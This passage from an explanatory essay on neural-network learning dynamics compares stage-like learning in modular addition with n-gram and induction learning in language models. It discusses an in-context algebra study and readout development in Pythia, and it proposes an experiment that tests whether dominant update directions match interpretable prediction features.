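Smooth learning can produce similar curves whenever outputs at nearby times resemble each other more than outputs at distant times. Checkpoint spacing also affects where the bends fall, since checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis give turning points spaced evenly on that axis. A bend is better evidence for a stage if it falls away from these expected positions and coincides with an independently measured change.

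### Group problems without fixed symbols

A task between modular arithmetic and language gives a more useful comparison. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "ab=c", each stating the product of two elements of a group. The groups included cyclic groups, which work like addition modulo $n$, and the rotations and reflections of polygons. The meanings of the 16 symbols changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer them from earlier facts in the same sequence.

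The model acquired its skills in this order:

| Skill | How it improved |
|---|---|
| Predicting "=" and "," | With the first sharp drop in the loss |
| Recognising which symbols belong to the same group | Soon afterwards |
| Copying the answer to a repeated fact, then using "ab=c" to answer "ba=" | With another sharp drop |
| Recognising the identity element, and ruling out impossible answers | Gradually, both at about the same time |
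| Combining several facts through associativity | Last, and only partly |

The identity element leaves every other element unchanged, like zero in addition. The model rules out answers using the fact that multiplying $x$ by two different elements gives two different results. If $xb=g$ is known, $g$ can't also be the answer to $xy$.

Todd and colleagues found the same sequence of drops and plateaus in the loss across seeds and configurations, although they analyse one representative model in most detail. The copying transition is fairly strong evidence for a discrete stage, because the skills are different computations and the transition appears in the loss as well as in accuracy. The later skills improve gradually, which is weaker evidence for discrete stages.

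The order also roughly matches how useful each skill is. Averaged over sequence lengths, copying repeated facts could solve 68% of training problems, and swapping the two elements could solve another 12%. Of what was left, the identity rule accounted for 4%, ruling out answers for 3% and associativity for 4%. Associativity came last even though it covered slightly more of the remaining problems than ruling out answers did, so the difficulty of a computation probably matters too.

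Later skills partly use the same components as earlier ones. Todd and colleagues copied the output of single attention heads from sequences with a repeated fact into sequences without one. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head lowers the score of the identity element when the model solves identity problems. These tests used a trained model, so they can't show that the identity skill depended on copying to develop.

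The model did not learn the Fourier solution that networks usually find for modular addition, even though many of its problems came from cyclic groups. This makes sense because the Fourier solution requires each token to have a fixed position on a circle. When a token can stand for any number, its average position is the centre of the circle. The functions a model learns therefore depend on how tokens get their meaning as well as on the symmetry of the task.

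Natural language has both kinds of token. Most words mean roughly the same thing in every document, while a new name or a defined term gets much of its meaning from the document it appears in. A language model could therefore learn some functions over fixed token identities and others over relations within the text.

### Comparing the two kinds of learning

Modular addition and language differ in several ways that bear on whether their stages could come from the same process:

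| | Modular addition | Language |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learns | Waves that can replace one another | Predictors that use more and more information |
| What mostly determines the order or choice | Initial weights | Frequencies in the data, and the architecture |
| Natural functions | Known from the symmetry of the task | Known only in part |
| Reuse | A frequency may serve several tasks | New circuits use components of earlier ones |

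Frequencies are interchangeable because of a symmetry. If $a+b=c$ modulo $p$, then $ma+mb=mc$, and multiplying the numbers by $m$ turns a wave of frequency $k$ into one of frequency $mk$. When $p$ is prime, a suitable $m$ can turn any frequency into any other. The complete table of sums therefore can't determine which frequency a model learns, so the choice must come from the initial weights, the encoding of the numbers or the particular training pairs.

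Relabelling words cannot turn unigram statistics into bigram statistics. A bigram predictor also uses the previous word, so its average loss is never higher than a unigram predictor's on the text from which both were counted. This is why models trained from different seeds can use different frequencies for addition but still learn n-grams in the same order.

Reuse also means different things in the two settings. In Xu's network trained on three tasks, addition and $a^2+b^2$ may share a function. An induction head instead depends on the output of a previous-token head as its input, and this dependence can exist even if the two heads respond to quite different inputs.

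### Could one process produce both?

Modular addition and language could follow the same learning dynamics, even though different factors determine the order of learning in each. In saddle-to-saddle learning, the strengths of the components in the data can set the order in which they are learned, and the initial weights can break ties. Modular addition could be a case with many ties, and language a case with few.

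A functional description also suits the n-gram predictors, since each is a function of the context and the gradient nearly vanishes at the corresponding solutions in simplified transformers. A model moving from the unigram solution to the bigram solution would change its predictions along a single function, the difference between the two predictors. The dominant updates as the model leaves the unigram solution could well produce this function.

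There are also good reasons to expect a different process in language models. The networks trained on modular arithmetic generalise only after a long delay, whereas language models mostly learn patterns that help with new text straight away. Xu notes that neither of the two language models groks. The spectral gap in modular arithmetic falls around grokking, while the spectral ratio in TinyStories rises during the fastest learning and falls when learning slows.

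Language models also have to learn many more functions than a network for modular addition, which can strengthen the same few frequencies throughout training. A complete bigram table for a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens has 25 million entries, and models learn the common pairs first. The updates in one short window might still follow a single pattern, but that pattern would have to keep changing as the model moved on to rarer pairs. A language model could therefore have a small functional subspace at every moment but no single one that lasts for a whole stage.

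So the evidence fairly clearly favours different sources of order, but it doesn't yet show whether there are one or two kinds of dynamics. Finding out requires measuring how the updates change a language model's predictions.

### An experiment that could decide

Xu says the critical test is whether a language model's spectral edge aligns with some interpretable set of functions. The n-gram predictors and the induction rule are such a set for early training.

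The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues would be a good place to start because its stages are already known. Researchers could choose 100 points in training, most of them early, and save 21 consecutive copies of the model's parameters at each, which would give 20 updates per point. With 3 million parameters of 4 bytes each, the copies would take up about 25 gigabytes. Repeating the analysis with updates that span 10 and 50 steps would show whether the result depends on their length.

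For each dominant direction $v_k$, they would then measure the change in every predicted probability:

$$r_k(y\mid c)=\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,p_{\theta+\varepsilon v_k}(y\mid c)\right|_{\varepsilon=0},$$

where $c$ is the context and $y$ a possible next token. Unlike the squared response in Xu's modular experiments, this keeps its sign. It is also linear in the direction, so the response to $\alpha v_1+\beta v_2$ is $\alpha r_1+\beta r_2$. The span of the responses then stays the same when the dominant directions rotate among themselves, which removes one of the problems with the original definition.

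The directions should cover all the weights. Xu's modular experiments used only the attention weights, but bigram subnetworks lie mostly in the MLP layers, so using only attention weights in a language model could miss an entire stage. The original two-layer model has no MLP layers, so the experiment would also need a second model that has them.

The next step is to find which known functions explain the response. With $q_n$ for the n-gram predictor and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, suitable features are

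$$u_1=q_1-\frac1V,\qquad u_2=q_2-q_1,\qquad u_3=q_3-q_2.$$

Each feature contains only what its predictor adds to the previous predictor. In the earlier example of two tokens that repeat with probability 0.9, $u_2$ for token A is +0.4 after A and −0.4 after B, and these values average to zero. On the text used for counting, the three features are uncorrelated in this sense, so a regression can separate them. The raw n-gram probabilities overlap heavily, so using them instead would make the regression results harder to interpret.

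An induction feature could be the fraction of times that $y$ followed the current token earlier in the text. On ordinary text, this feature overlaps with the bigram feature because common token pairs also recur within a document. The researchers should therefore also use repeated random tokens, as tests for induction heads do.

Any update that lowers the loss moves predictions towards the data, so some match with these features is almost guaranteed. The test needs controls that account for this:

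1. Random directions with the same amount of movement in each weight matrix show how sensitive the model is to changes of any kind.
2. Random mixtures of the same 20 updates, scaled to lower the loss equally, show whether the dominant directions differ from recent learning in general.
3. The model's remaining error shows what a learner would do if it corrected everything at the same relative rate.
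4. A model in which only the last layer of weights can learn shows what happens without the products of weights that cause pauses.

Suppose bigrams account for 60% of the remaining error and trigrams for 40%. A response with the same proportions would give no evidence of a bigram stage, but one that was 95% bigrams would, as long as the controls were not similarly skewed toward bigrams. Fitting the regression on one set of texts and testing it on another would keep a large number of features from inflating the result.

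The unembedding matrix, or readout, needs separate treatment because a model's internal states can contain information before the readout turns it into correct predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Pythia-1B. At training step 1,000, the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final model's readout to the same internal state made "are" more probable than "is".

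If a token's logit is $h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the last internal state and $w$ the token's row in the readout, the change between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta\ell=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w.$$

Only the first term comes from the internal state alone. He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganised mainly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, which is also when Pythia's predictions are most like a bigram model's. In small models trained from the same initial weights, raising the learning rate for the readout alone made the readout develop earlier and had little effect on the final loss. They trained each of these models only once, but the result suggests that when a stage appears to occur can depend on the readout.

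The experiment should therefore measure responses in the internal states and in the outputs separately, and repeat some runs with a different learning rate for the readout. If this change shifted the timing of a supposed bigram stage but not the development of the internal states, the stage would show when the model expresses the information rather than when it learns it.

At least five seeds would show whether the functions recur. The possible results have different implications:

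| Result for the dominant directions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They favour n-gram features in the same order for every seed, with switches at stage boundaries | Functional stages whose order comes from the data or architecture |
| They favour a few functions, but these differ between seeds | Selection more like that in modular addition |
| They favour the right kind of feature, but for constantly changing tokens | Small functional subspaces that don't last for a whole stage |
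| They are no more selective than the controls | Dominant directions that reflect the pace of training more than its content |

Even the clearest of these patterns would only be a correlation. To test causes, researchers could train for a few hundred steps with the part of each update along the dominant directions removed. A control run could remove an equally large part along other recent directions. If the dominant directions are responsible for learning bigrams, removing them should delay bigram learning more than it delays other improvements. Another test would be to train on text where all tokens are equally common. The unigram feature is then zero, so its stage should disappear.

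A negative result would mean little unless the method works on tasks where the functions are known. It should first recover the frequencies that each network uses for modular addition and for subtraction, where Xu's original method failed. It should then succeed on in-context algebra. Researchers can label every algebra problem by the skills that could solve it, then check whether the dominant updates favour copying when copying appears.
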